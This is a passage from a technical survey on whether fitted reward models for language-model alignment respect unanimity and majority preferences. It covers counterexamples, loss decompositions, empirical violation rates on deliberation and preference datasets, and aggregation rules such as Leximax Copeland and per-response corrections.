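5. Moving one twin by (δ, 2δ) improves it on both features, so all three voters now prefer it. Its score falls by about 3δ.

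Limiting the parameters ensures that a best-fitting network exists and that moving a twin slightly cannot make the best-fitting network entirely different. The theorem does not cover networks with unlimited weights. Hollender and Kraiczy state the theorem only for unanimity, but the example also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters share a ranking that a single unit could produce.

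Reward models for language models are much deeper than the shallow networks covered by Hollender and Kraiczy's proof. They conjecture that their result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of frozen features, and even to transformers of a fixed architecture, the kind of network behind language models, but they have not proved either extension. Their proof counts the folds of a shallow network, and a deeper network can fold in far more complicated ways. The construction also uses a number of responses that grows roughly with the cube of the width, reaching about 1.5 billion at width 1,000, although much smaller examples may exist.

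### Classes that can give the responses any scores

These counterexamples depend on choosing the function class before the responses. If we keep the responses fixed and enlarge the class, the violation eventually disappears. For example, the four responses that produce a violation with a linear reward do not produce one with a quadratic reward, because a quadratic can give any scores to four responses that do not all lie on one line. Its best fit therefore gives the same scores as a fit with free scores, where p′, with five wins to p's two, scores 1.14 higher than p.

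The same reasoning applies to any class that can give the responses any combination of scores. Its lowest loss equals that of free scores, and the same scores achieve it. With complete comparisons, the fit therefore respects every unanimous preference. It also violates majority rule wherever free scores do, so enlarging the class cannot guarantee pairwise majority consistency.

How rich a function class must be to remove the failures depends on the number of responses. A linear reward with d features can give any scores to at most d + 1 responses in general position. A quadratic in two features can do so for six, but a reversal is possible with seven.

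*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a neural network with one hidden layer of width n can match any values at n + 1 points, so a width of 26 would be enough for the 27 responses that defeat a network of width 2. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a result that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d parameters can fit any labels on N points with d features. For the 27 responses, that is 56 parameters, compared with 9 in the network of width 2.

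*Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) explains that matching arbitrary real values at N points takes a number of parameters at least proportional to N. Every network of fixed size therefore has some set of responses that it cannot score freely. This doesn't prove that the network would reverse a unanimous preference on those responses, so the conjecture about deeper networks needs its own proof.

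A function class can satisfy unanimity by approximating the free scores closely enough. With m responses and complete comparisons, a unanimously preferred response scores at least 4/m higher than the other response in the free fit, so a close enough approximation also ranks the pair correctly. Approximating the scores can take fewer parameters than matching them exactly. *Memorization capacity* describes a deep network that memorizes N points with on the order of N^(2/3) parameters if the points are far enough apart. The twins in the counterexamples do not meet this condition because they can be arbitrarily close together.

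Close pairs also require a very steep reward. For δ = 0.01, p and p′ are 0.014 apart, and the quadratic must rise by 1.14 over that distance, a slope of about 80. Penalizing large coefficients discourages such slopes and can bring the reversal back. With any equal penalty on the quadratic's squared coefficients, the fit ranks p′ below p once δ is small enough, although the difference in reward is then tiny. The guarantee therefore depends on how developers train the reward as well as on what the class can represent.

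Reward models often have billions of parameters and learn from thousands of comparisons, so they probably have enough capacity to score every training response freely. The free-score guarantee still doesn't apply to them, because it also requires complete comparisons and most training responses appear in only one pair.

The guarantee also covers only the responses in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who were not among the annotators. Nasipuri and colleagues show how flexibility can conflict with this. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score, so the reward is linear if every correction is zero and amounts to free scores if the corrections are unlimited. If the only feature is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for b produce the ranking b, c, a,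 which no linear reward can produce. But a new response has no correction, so only the linear part can score it.

### A larger class can break a correct ranking

Enlarging the class does not always bring the fit closer to the free-score guarantee, as shown by the six-response example, where all three voters prefer c′ to c. The table compares three classes at ε = 0.01, each containing all the rewards in the class above it.

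| Reward | Total loss | Score of c′ minus score of c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the second feature only | 29.8 | +0.014 |
| Linear in both features | 29.4 | −0.004 |
| Free scores | 28.7 | +0.75 |

The loss falls at every step, as it must when the class grows, but the order of c′ and c is right at first, then wrong, then right again.

With only the second feature, the reward model gives a, a′, b and b′ the same score, because all four have the value 1 on this feature, and it can't reproduce any voter's full ranking. The values for c′ and c are close to 0. Voters prefer each of the four to c′ and to c by two to one, so the weight is positive, at about 0.7. The score is therefore higher for c′ than for c, because c′ has a slightly larger value on the feature.

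Once the first feature is available, it gets almost all the weight, and c′ scores lower than c because it has slightly less of that feature. With free scores, c′ again scores higher than c, with seven wins to c's four.

The order in which features are added also matters. A reward that uses only the first feature ranks c′ below c, and adding the second does not correct this ranking. Developers who add features to improve a reward model therefore can't assume that it will still respect the preferences it respected before, and would have to test them again.

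### Richer representations and the loss

Dong and colleagues also found that a richer representation can have a cost, but their result concerns the loss, not unanimity. It builds on their split of a reward model's excess loss over an ideal predictor into embedding loss and agreement cost. Let p_ij be the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j, and let q_ij be the average of this share over all pairs that the features cannot distinguish from (i, j). The excess loss per vote is then exactly

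average of KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij) + average of KL(q_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)).

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting a share q when the true share is p. The first average is the embedding loss, and the second is the agreement cost. The split is exact because the reward predicts the same share for all pairs that the features cannot distinguish, so the second term depends only on their average share.

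Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses u, v and w, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of annotators prefer u to v, two-thirds prefer v to w, and two-thirds prefer w to u. A reward that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish u from w. Against v, u gets two-thirds of the votes and w gets one-third, so their average share is one-half. A reward that gives every response the same score matches these averages exactly, and all the excess is embedding loss.

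With both features, the reward can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. But to match the votes, each response would have to score log 2 higher than the next one around the cycle. No scores can do this, because the three gaps would add up to 2.08, and score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit is again a three-way tie, and all the excess is now agreement cost instead of embedding loss. The total is still 0.038 per vote, averaged over random draws of two responses.

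Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation gets finer, the average squared difference between p_ij and q_ij never rises and a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. They conclude that the best representation size depends on the dataset and that very small and very large representations can both be suboptimal. They prove similar bounds for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

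The conclusion about size needs some qualification because a finer representation can reproduce every reward that a coarser one allows, provided it keeps all the coarser one's distinctions and the function that turns features into scores is unrestricted. The lowest possible loss on the same data therefore cannot rise. A larger representation can still do worse if training stops short of the best fit or if the reward generalizes poorly to new data, but the decomposition doesn't establish that either happens. A rising lower bound on the agreement cost also doesn't imply that the cost itself rises.

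The bounds also apply only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the average vote share q_ij on any pair. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the free-score fit to the five-voter profile violates it by predicting that 78% of voters prefer a to c when only 60% do. The exact split of the loss holds without this condition.

The size of the loss does not reliably show whether a reward respects unanimity. In the six-response example, the reward that uses only the second feature has a total excess loss of 3.08, made up of 1.02 in embedding loss and 2.06 in agreement cost. Adding the first feature removes the embedding loss and raises the agreement cost to 2.63. The total falls by 0.45, but the reward now reverses the unanimous preference. In the cycle of u, v and w, no scores can fit the votes well, but there is no unanimous preference to violate.

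### Training the representation and the reward together

Developers usually train the features and the final layer of a reward model together, but Dong and colleagues argue that this may not produce a good representation by itself. They study a loop in which each round fits the representation and the reward r to comparisons of the current responses, then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·r). The next round draws its comparisons from the new mix of responses.

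Fitting lowers the loss on the current responses, but the change in the mix of responses can raise it again. If the features capture vote shares worst for the high-scoring responses, the average error grows as those responses become more common. These responses may also form more majority cycles than the ones they replace. The loop does not ensure that either problem shrinks from one round to the next.

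The loop can stop changing only when all the responses the language model still produces for a prompt have the same score, since otherwise the next round would change their probabilities again. Dong and colleagues call this outcome degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything. It may be less alarming than it sounds, because the remaining responses could be good or bad, and the scores would also be equal if the model had settled on one good response.

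The loop also differs from a standard RLHF run, which penalizes drift from a fixed starting model. In the loop, each round starts from the previous round's probabilities, so changes accumulate. The result therefore provides little evidence about a reward model fit once to a fixed dataset. For such a model, training the features means searching a larger function class. Hollender and Kraiczy's conjecture implies that even a transformer trained this way could reverse a unanimous preference at its best fit, but no one has proved the conjecture.

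## How often do fitted reward models violate the axioms?

Theorists chose the features and voters in the counterexamples to make a fitted reward reverse a unanimous preference, so the counterexamples prove that this can happen, but not that it happens often. In the best measurement so far, by Nasipuri and colleagues, a linear reward with 768 features reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences in real people's rankings. Both rates were higher with fewer features. No one seems to have published such rates for a full-size reward model in which training also adjusts the language model.

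### Five voters and four statements

The rankings come from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system meant to help groups find common ground. According to PrefLib, an online library of voting data, in each election five participants gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements that combined those opinions, and the participants ranked the statements. PrefLib holds 2,710 of these elections.

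Nasipuri and colleagues repeatedly sampled 500 elections and fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements in each sample. A frozen sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, turned each question and statement into 768 numbers. A reward unrelated to the votes would have reversed about half of each kind of preference.

The combined rate was 17.51%, which implies that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Each election has four statements, which form six pairs, so the 500 elections have about 3,000 pairs. The fit reversed roughly 17 of some 750 unanimous preferences, or about one per 30 elections. It also reversed about 500 of the other majority preferences, or about one per election.

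These counts cover the same votes the reward was fitted to, so they measure how well the fit preserved those preferences, not how it would rank statements on a new topic.

### More features helped

Nasipuri and colleagues also compressed the 768 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This let them change the number of features while keeping the kind of votes the same.

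| Questions | Features | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.93% | 36.53% |
| 100 | 50 | 11.13% | 33.36% |
| 100 | 75 | 7.92% | 30.68% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.70% | 29.03% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.34% | 31.40% |
| 500 | 200 | 6.70% | 30.20% |
| 500 | 250 | 6.29% | 29.69% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34% | 26.35% |
| 500 | 768 | 2.24% | 22.71% |

For a given number of questions, both rates fell every time the number of features rose. In the six-response example, adding a feature broke a correct ranking, but these averages show no such effect. Some individual pairs may still have gone from right to wrong even though the averages fell.

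The fit reversed 5.70% of the unanimous preferences with 100 features and 100 questions, and 6.70% with 200 features and 500 questions. More questions made the task harder, which makes sense because the number of score gaps to fit rose from 300 to 1,500.

The ratio of features to gaps doesn't fully explain the violation rate. With one feature for every three gaps, the rate was 5.70% for 100 questions but only 3.34% for 500. This is probably because people's preferences follow some common patterns across topics, and 500 features describe those patterns better than 100 do. If every question needed its own unrelated adjustments, the two rates should have been about the same.

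The trend is harder to interpret because every weight had to stay between −1 and 1, so adding features also allowed larger score gaps. A limit on the weights can reverse a preference by itself, as Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example showed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger score gaps rather than the extra information in the features.

### What free scores would have done

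Free scores would have respected every unanimous preference, so the 2.24% violation rate must come from the restrictions on the reward or from stopping the fit too early. Nasipuri and colleagues left some pairs out of the loss to break majority cycles, but with only four statements per question and no tied rankings, those omissions cannot make free scores reverse a unanimous preference.

The optimizer had at most 100 iterations to set 768 weights, which may not have been enough. Most of these reversals were avoidable with the same features, since another method for choosing the weights reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences.

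Without a free-score fit for comparison, it is harder to tell where the 22.71% comes from, but we can narrow down which reversals the aggregation rule could have caused.

When five participants compare every pair of four statements, free scores always respect a 4–1 majority but can reverse a 3–2 majority. Suppose four participants rank statement x above statement y. Each of them gives x at least one more win than y, for a total lead of at least four. The dissenter can reduce that lead by at most three, by ranking y first and x last. In a 3–2 split, the three supporters guarantee x a lead of only three wins, and the two dissenters can reduce it by as many as six.

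Ranking by total wins would usually preserve even 3–2 majorities. If all participants ranked the statements at random, it would reverse about 9% of these majorities and produce a tie in another 15%. Real rankings are not random, and sharply divided groups could raise these rates. Still, to explain the whole 22.71%, the aggregation rule would have to reverse well over 22.71% of the 3–2 majorities, because it can't reverse any of the 4–1 ones. The linear restriction or an unfinished fit probably accounts for most of the reversals.

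Reporting 3–2 and 4–1 votes separately would be a better test. Any reversed 4–1 vote in a question without omitted pairs would point to the features, the weight limit or the optimizer as the cause, just as a reversed unanimous vote does.

### Simulated voters

Nasipuri and colleagues used simulations to study how disagreement affects the fit. They gave each response random features and ranked the responses with a random linear reward. Each voter's ranking was a noisy copy of this reference ranking, generated with the standard Mallows model. Voters all have the same ranking at the lowest noise setting and completely random rankings at the highest.

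In the largest simulation, 11 voters ranked 50 responses with 25 features, and the researchers repeated each setting 20 times. The linear Bradley–Terry reward violated substantially more preferences than the other methods tested, and the difference grew as voters disagreed more. This is consistent with Hollender and Kraiczy's explanation that disagreement limits the weights.

The results for unanimity are less reliable when disagreement is high. If 11 voters rank responses at random, they all agree on only about one pair in 1,024. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so a run would contain about one unanimous preference on average, and the violation rate would depend on how the fitted model ranked that one pair.

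Three smaller simulations each had three voters and five features, with 6, 10 and 15 responses respectively. The one with six responses comes closest to a free-score control, because a linear reward with five features and unlimited weights can produce any differences between six responses' scores. Unanimity violations in that simulation could come only from the limit on the weights or from the optimizer. With 10 or 15 responses, the features also restrict the scores.

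The largest simulation differs from the smaller ones in the number of voters, features and responses, so these simulations do not isolate the effect of adding voters or features. The deliberation data are better evidence on the effect of adding features.

### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues also varied the size of the representation, but they measured loss instead of counting reversed preferences. They used three datasets of human preferences:

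- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences.
- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers in conversations with several turns.

The features came from two frozen sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2. One dataset was synthetic, with different types of annotators whose partly conflicting tastes could form majority cycles. For each number of dimensions, the researchers grouped items with the same features and gave each group a free score.

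As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. On Jester, Sushi and the synthetic data, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. For MT-Bench, Dong and colleagues say only that this may be the case.

The synthetic result needs a different explanation from the paper's. Each added dimension only split existing groups, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data could not rise. If the measured loss rose, either gradient descent had not found the best scores or the estimates were noisy because they came from random samples.

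They also tested direct preference optimization. They took the rewards implied by a fixed language model and averaged them within each group. The total loss can rise with more dimensions here because they did not refit the scores. A rise would show that those scores fit the finer groups poorly, but other scores might fit them well.

In a final experiment on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues ran their joint training loop for ten rounds, starting with a representation that treated all responses as identical. Total excess loss and embedding error both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions. This supports their warning that joint training is not guaranteed to find the best representation, at least when nothing keeps the mix of responses close to where it started.

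None of these experiments measured how often the scores contradict a unanimous preference. The loss is a poor substitute for that measurement, because in the six-response example, scores with a lower loss reversed a unanimous preference.

### Full-size reward models

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full-size test in their study of diverging preferences. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They then tested each on 500 held-out pairs, sorted by how much the annotators agreed. A pair with a clear preference counted as high-agreement if no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

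On high-agreement pairs, reward models trained on majority labels gave their preferred response an average 79% chance of winning on MultiPref and 75% on HelpSteer2. For models trained on every annotator's label, the averages were 67% and 72%. These numbers measure how strongly a model favored its own choice, whether or not the annotators agreed with it, so a model that confidently chose the wrong response would also get a high number.

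The researchers also reported accuracies of about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2 for the models trained on majority labels. They measured accuracy against all annotators' labels, including those on disputed pairs, where no single choice can match everyone. We therefore can't tell from these results how many unanimous preferences the models reversed.

Researchers could get that count from the same datasets just by comparing each training pair's scores with its votes. If each response appears in only one pair, free scores agree with the majority on every training pair. So if a trained reward model reverses any of those pairs, unanimous or not, the cause is its shared parameters or training that stopped before they fit the votes.

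The free-score guarantee covers only the responses in the training data. A reversal on a pair left out of training is therefore an error in generalization rather than a failure to combine recorded votes, although it matters just as much to users.

A fuller test would have the same panel rank several responses to each prompt, as in the deliberation data, and train the encoder along with the final layer. Training the encoder could reduce the number of reversals, since a full-size model can probably give the training responses almost any scores. The test would also measure the size of each reversed gap. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals without reporting how far apart the scores were, and a gap as small as the 0.004 in the six-response example does little harm.

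### Is unanimity too rare to matter?

Large groups almost never agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge this, as do Halpern and colleagues. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of preferring response a, five annotators all choose it 59% of the time, but fifty do so only 0.5% of the time. With enough annotators, a reward model could satisfy unanimity because there were no unanimous preferences to violate.

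However, preference datasets usually have small panels. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. In the deliberation data, five people all agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with the 6% we would expect if everyone flipped a coin.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that, on average, 63% of annotators chose the majority option in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reddit TL;DR had the most agreement even though it had the largest panels, with 7.56 annotators on average. These averages don't show how often everyone agreed, but they suggest that the task can affect agreement more than the number of annotators does.

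A small panel can agree unanimously even when the population is divided. If 80% of people prefer a to b, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer a about a third of the time. A reward model that then ranks b above a contradicts every vote collected on that pair, but its ranking may still match the preference of the other 20% of the population.

Unanimity is also more common when the voters are written principles, because their number stays small no matter how many comparisons developers collect. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more realistic and more important in this setting than with many human annotators, but nobody seems to have measured how often reward models trained on principles' votes violate it.

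The failure doesn't require unanimity. Suppose 300 voters hold the rankings from the six-response example, so all of them prefer c′ to c. If three voters changed their minds about that pair alone, the fitted weights would hardly move, and the linear reward would still rank c above c′ even though 99% of voters would prefer c′. Free scores would rank the pair correctly, because with six responses and complete comparisons they respect every majority above five-sixths (about 83%). Researchers testing for harm from shared weights can therefore check every pair with a majority above a threshold like this, which gives them many more pairs than unanimity alone.

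## Can the guarantee be restored while keeping a feature-based reward?

The guarantee can be restored, but every known way to restore it has a condition that ordinary preference data may not meet. The usual fit respects unanimous preferences if the compared pairs cover the feature space evenly enough. A different aggregation rule can respect them on any set of responses for which a suitable linear reward exists. Adding a separate correction to each response's linear score always restores the guarantee for responses in the data, but not for other responses.

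### Comparisons as directions

A voter with linear preferences chooses between two responses only by the direction of their difference vector. A voter with weights v likes a direction x when v·x is positive, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Hollender and Kraiczy can therefore define a stronger form of unanimity that also covers pairs nobody has compared. It requires the fitted weights θ to satisfy θ·x > 0 whenever every voter likes the direction x. When the voters agree on at least one direction, a reward passes this test exactly when its weights are a mixture of the voters' weights with no negative coefficients. In the six-response example, the voters' weights were (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the fitted weights were about (0.468, 0). The reward fails the test because producing those fitted weights requires multiplying (−1, 0) by a negative number.

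Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear fit passes the test if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all difference vectors have the same length. At least two voters must have different directions, since otherwise the weights could grow without limit. The theorem covers the logistic loss and many other convex losses.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every voter likes some direction x of length 1, but the fitted weights θ give θ·x < 0. Now reflect θ in the plane perpendicular to x:

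θ′ = θ − 2(θ·x)x.

The reflected weights have the same length as θ, and for every voter

v·θ′ = v·θ − 2(θ·x)(v·x) > v·θ,

because θ·x is negative and v·x is positive. So θ′ points more nearly in the direction of every voter's weights than θ does. When the comparisons look the same from every direction, a voter's total loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Reflecting θ therefore lowers every voter's loss, so θ can't have been the best fit. Hollender and Kraiczy rotate θ toward x instead of reflecting it, but the idea is the same.

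For the logistic loss, the symmetry also implies that the fitted weights point exactly along the average of the voters' weights, after scaling each voter's weights to length 1. For the three voters in the six-response example, this average is about (0.14, 0.47), which ranks c′ above c, as all three voters do.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for free scores because it extends to responses outside the data. But it requires every voter's preferences to be linear in the features, which the free-score guarantee does not.

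### Uniform directions are not enough

The lengths of the difference vectors matter too. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear fit can reverse a unanimous preference even when comparisons cover all directions uniformly, if some directions have longer vectors than others.

Suppose there are two features and two groups of voters. One group has 60% of the votes, and its weights point at 45°, halfway between the two features. The other has 40%, and its weights point at 223°, almost the opposite way. The groups disagree about nearly everything, but both like directions between 133° and 135°. If all difference vectors have the same length, the fitted weights point at 49°, which is less than 90° from the agreed directions, so the reward ranks pairs in those directions the way both groups do.

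If differences in the second feature are now twice as long as differences in the first, and the difference vectors trace an ellipse in between, the fitted weights turn to about 42°. That is more than 90° from every direction the voters agree on, so the reward reverses all of these unanimous preferences. The weights turn because a longer vector produces a larger score gap from the same weight, so the fit needs less weight on the second feature to predict the votes.

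Hollender and Kraiczy note that the theorem still holds when vectors vary in length, as long as every direction has the same mix of short and long vectors, and the lengths are bounded and do not depend on the voter.

Majority consistency fails even with uniform directions and equal lengths. If 51% of votes come from voters who care only about helpfulness and 49% from voters who care only about harmlessness, the fitted weights are in the ratio 51 to 49. Matching the majority in every direction would instead require ignoring harmlessness completely. The fitted weights change smoothly with the vote shares, but majority consistency requires all the weight to switch from one feature to the other at 50%.

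### How far real data are from these conditions

Real difference vectors vary widely in length. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between the two responses in each pair of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Distances were smallest for reasoning tasks and much larger for safety and chat. This makes sense because a correct program and one with a single logical error can look almost identical, while a refusal looks nothing like a harmful answer. The length of a difference vector therefore depends on what the pair is about, and its direction probably does too.

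Indirect evidence also suggests that the directions are uneven. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the difference vectors of 550,000 preference pairs and sorted the directions by how much the data varied along them. They used each of the top 100 directions as a reward. The direction with the most variation had the highest overall accuracy, and most of the others that did well were among the top 40. If the data were perfectly even, it would vary equally along every direction, and this order would be arbitrary.

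The guarantee can still hold when the features vary unevenly. If we stretch or mix the features and leave the weights unpenalized, the weights adjust to compensate and the fitted reward stays the same. So the guarantee holds for any stretched version of an evenly spread set of comparisons, such as a bell-shaped cloud of difference vectors that is wide in some directions and narrow in others. The ellipse example is different because it changed only the vectors' lengths, while stretching the features would also have turned the vectors toward the long axis.

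Hollender and Kraiczy suggest scaling every difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss. This doesn't change what linear voters prefer. But if the original vectors form a stretched cloud, the ordinary fit is safe, and scaling alone can make it unsafe. The directions remain crowded, so two groups of voters like those above can then produce a reversal. It is safer to rescale the features first, so that the differences vary equally in all directions, and then scale the vectors to length 1. With thousands of features, that requires estimating the variation in many directions where the data hardly vary.

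Equal lengths also give a trivial difference as much influence as a large one. The voters in the theorem always recognize the better response, even when the two are close, but real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

Xie and colleagues use a milder correction, NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses. They do this because an update to the final layer is proportional to the prediction error times this distance, so close pairs have little effect even when the model ranks them wrongly. NormBT improved results on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5%. But it leaves the full difference vector inside the logistic function, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. In the ellipse example, dividing each loss by the length turns the fitted weights from 42° to about 39°, even further from the correct range.

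If few comparisons cover some directions, developers can give those comparisons more weight or collect more of them. AI judges can label extra pairs cheaply when the voters are written principles, but someone still has to find two responses that differ in the required direction. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons are needed to get close enough to uniform coverage.

### Why majority labels are not enough

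Ge and colleagues keep the data and change the rule instead. They first replace all the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This satisfies both axioms when scores are free and no pair is tied. With a linear reward, it restores majority consistency. When the majority preferences form a realizable ranking, the labels match the votes of a single person with that ranking, and a fit with unlimited weights approaches it.

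This works only if the weights are free to grow, since limiting them can reverse even a single voter's preference. Stopping training early can have the same effect. In the six-response example, starting from zero weights, gradient descent on majority labels initially ranks c above c′ because the larger differences between the other responses dominate the early steps.

Unanimity can still fail, however long training lasts. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that returns a realizable ranking and depends only on which response won each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Their example has four features and nine responses. Eight responses, labeled 1+, 1−, 2+, 2− and so on, have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth, the mixed response, has a value of 1/5 on all four features.

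Each of five voters ranks one of the plus responses first and the mixed response second, followed by the other plus responses and then the minus responses. No plus response is the first choice of more than two voters, so a majority prefers the mixed response to each of the others. But a linear reward cannot put the mixed response first, because the mixed response's score is one-fifth of the sum of the four weights. That is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has a score equal to that largest absolute weight.

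So the rule has to place some other response above the mixed one, but for each response it could choose, there is a set of rankings in which every voter prefers the mixed one. If the voters' first choices are 2+, 3+, 3+, 4+ and 4+, all five prefer the mixed response to 1+. If they are 1+, 1+, 3+, 3+ and 4+, all five prefer it to 2+. Ge and colleagues construct similar cases for 3+ and 4+, and arrange the rest of the rankings so that the same side wins every pair in all four cases. Every voter ranks the minus responses below the mixed one. A rule that uses only the winner of each pair gives the same answer in all four cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

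### Filling the ranking one position at a time

A rule that also knows which pairs are unanimous can avoid this failure. Ge and colleagues call theirs Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by a majority.
2. Go through the responses from the highest score down, and test whether some linear reward can put the response first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first to pass gets the top position.
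3. Keep that position fixed and fill the next one in the same way, until the ranking is complete.

Each test is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It searches for weights that score the preferred response at least 1 point higher in every required comparison. The number 1 is arbitrary, because any weights that order the responses correctly can be scaled up until the gaps are large enough.

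In the case where nobody ranks 1+ first, the mixed response has the highest Copeland score but can't take the top position. Responses 1+ and 2+ tie for the next highest score. Everyone prefers the mixed response to 1+, so 1+ fails the test and 2+ comes first, followed by the mixed response and then 1+.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of voters do, and raising the winner on someone's ballot never makes it lose first place. But Ge and colleagues show that the rule can violate separability. In their example, it ranks a above b for each of two groups of voters, but b above a when the groups' votes are combined.

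All of this requires a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee one by assuming that each voter's ranking is realizable. Real annotators may care about things the features don't capture, so such a reward may not exist. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing.

It also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. Voters don't have to submit full rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information from a sample of voters or from a linear model of each voter's answers. But with only one label per pair, every preference in the data looks unanimous, and the resulting constraints may contradict one another.

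Computing time is another cost. Testing each remaining response at each position could take about two million linear programs for 2,000 responses.

Like majority labels, this rule discards the vote margins. It determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, which also affect reinforcement learning. Minimizing the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss while requiring a small positive gap on every unanimous pair could keep those gaps meaningful. In the six-response example, ranking c′ above c would raise the total loss by only about 0.02. Ge and colleagues say the unanimity constraint can be added to other rules, but they warn of side effects. For example, the linear Kemeny rule, which minimizes disagreements with voters, satisfies separability on its own but not with the constraint.

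### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues do not assume that a suitable linear reward exists. They give each response i its own correction ε_i, so its score becomes

r(i) = θ·φ(i) + ε_i.

A linear program finds the smallest total correction, Σ|ε_i|, that puts the preferred response ahead by at least a chosen margin η in every unanimous or majority preference. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise very large weights could shrink the corrections without improving the order.

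If the majority preferences form a cycle, the researchers sort the responses by their number of majority defeats and drop every majority preference that goes against this order. Unanimous preferences survive because, with an odd number of voters, a unanimously preferred response always has fewer defeats than the response it beats. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it still gets the highest score. The program has a solution for any set of voter rankings and needs to be solved only once.

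Their smallest example has one voter, four responses, one feature and a margin of 1. The voter ranks the responses e, f, g, h from best to worst. The program chooses a weight of −1/62, which gives these scores:

| Response | Feature | Linear part | Correction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| f | −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| g | 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| h | −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

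The final scores follow the voter's ranking, and the corrections total about 3.03. The weight makes f lead g by exactly 1, so neither needs a correction.

The linear part on its own ranks the responses h, f, e, g, which reverses four of the voter's six preferences, whereas any positive weight would reverse only two. Because g is so far from the other responses, the program sets the weight to place g correctly and leaves the smaller differences to the corrections.

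### When only the linear part remains

A new response has no correction. Suppose the language model writes a response almost identical to e, with a feature value of −1.001. It would score about 0.016, while e scores 1.032, and it would rank below f even though the voter prefers e to f.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program, LP3, which also penalizes the linear part whenever it falls short of the margin on a pair. The penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, weighted by a number λ and added to the total correction. As λ grows, the linear part matters more relative to the corrections.

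LP3 does not repair the four-response example. The researchers report a positive weight of 0.0158 for λ = 30, but a weight of −1/62 minimizes both the total correction and the total shortfall, so it is the best weight for every λ. The penalty depends on how far a pair falls short, and the two pairs that a positive weight ranks incorrectly both involve the distant response g. An integer program that counts the pairs below the margin would give a positive weight once λ exceeds about 30, but integer programs can be too slow for large datasets.

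A larger λ can't guarantee unanimity for new responses either. LP3 treats a unanimous preference and a narrow majority the same way, so its linear part depends only on which side won each pair. The impossibility result with nine responses therefore applies to it.

With all 768 features, LP3 nonetheless reversed fewer preferences on the deliberation data than the Bradley–Terry fit. With 500 features, it still reversed fewer majority preferences but more unanimous ones (5.07% against 3.34%), probably because a 5–0 vote influences a Bradley–Terry fit more than a 3–2 split does, while LP3 treats both the same.

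### What the size of the correction means

The total correction shows how much the features leave unexplained. If the program ignored the features of m responses and used evenly spaced corrections, the total would be η·⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For four responses and a margin of η = 1, that is 4, compared with 3.03 in the example. The smallest total never exceeds this amount, and Nasipuri and colleagues constructed cases that require at least half of it. For LP3, the total can be larger but never exceeds (η + Δ·√d)·⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and Δ is the greatest distance between two compared responses.

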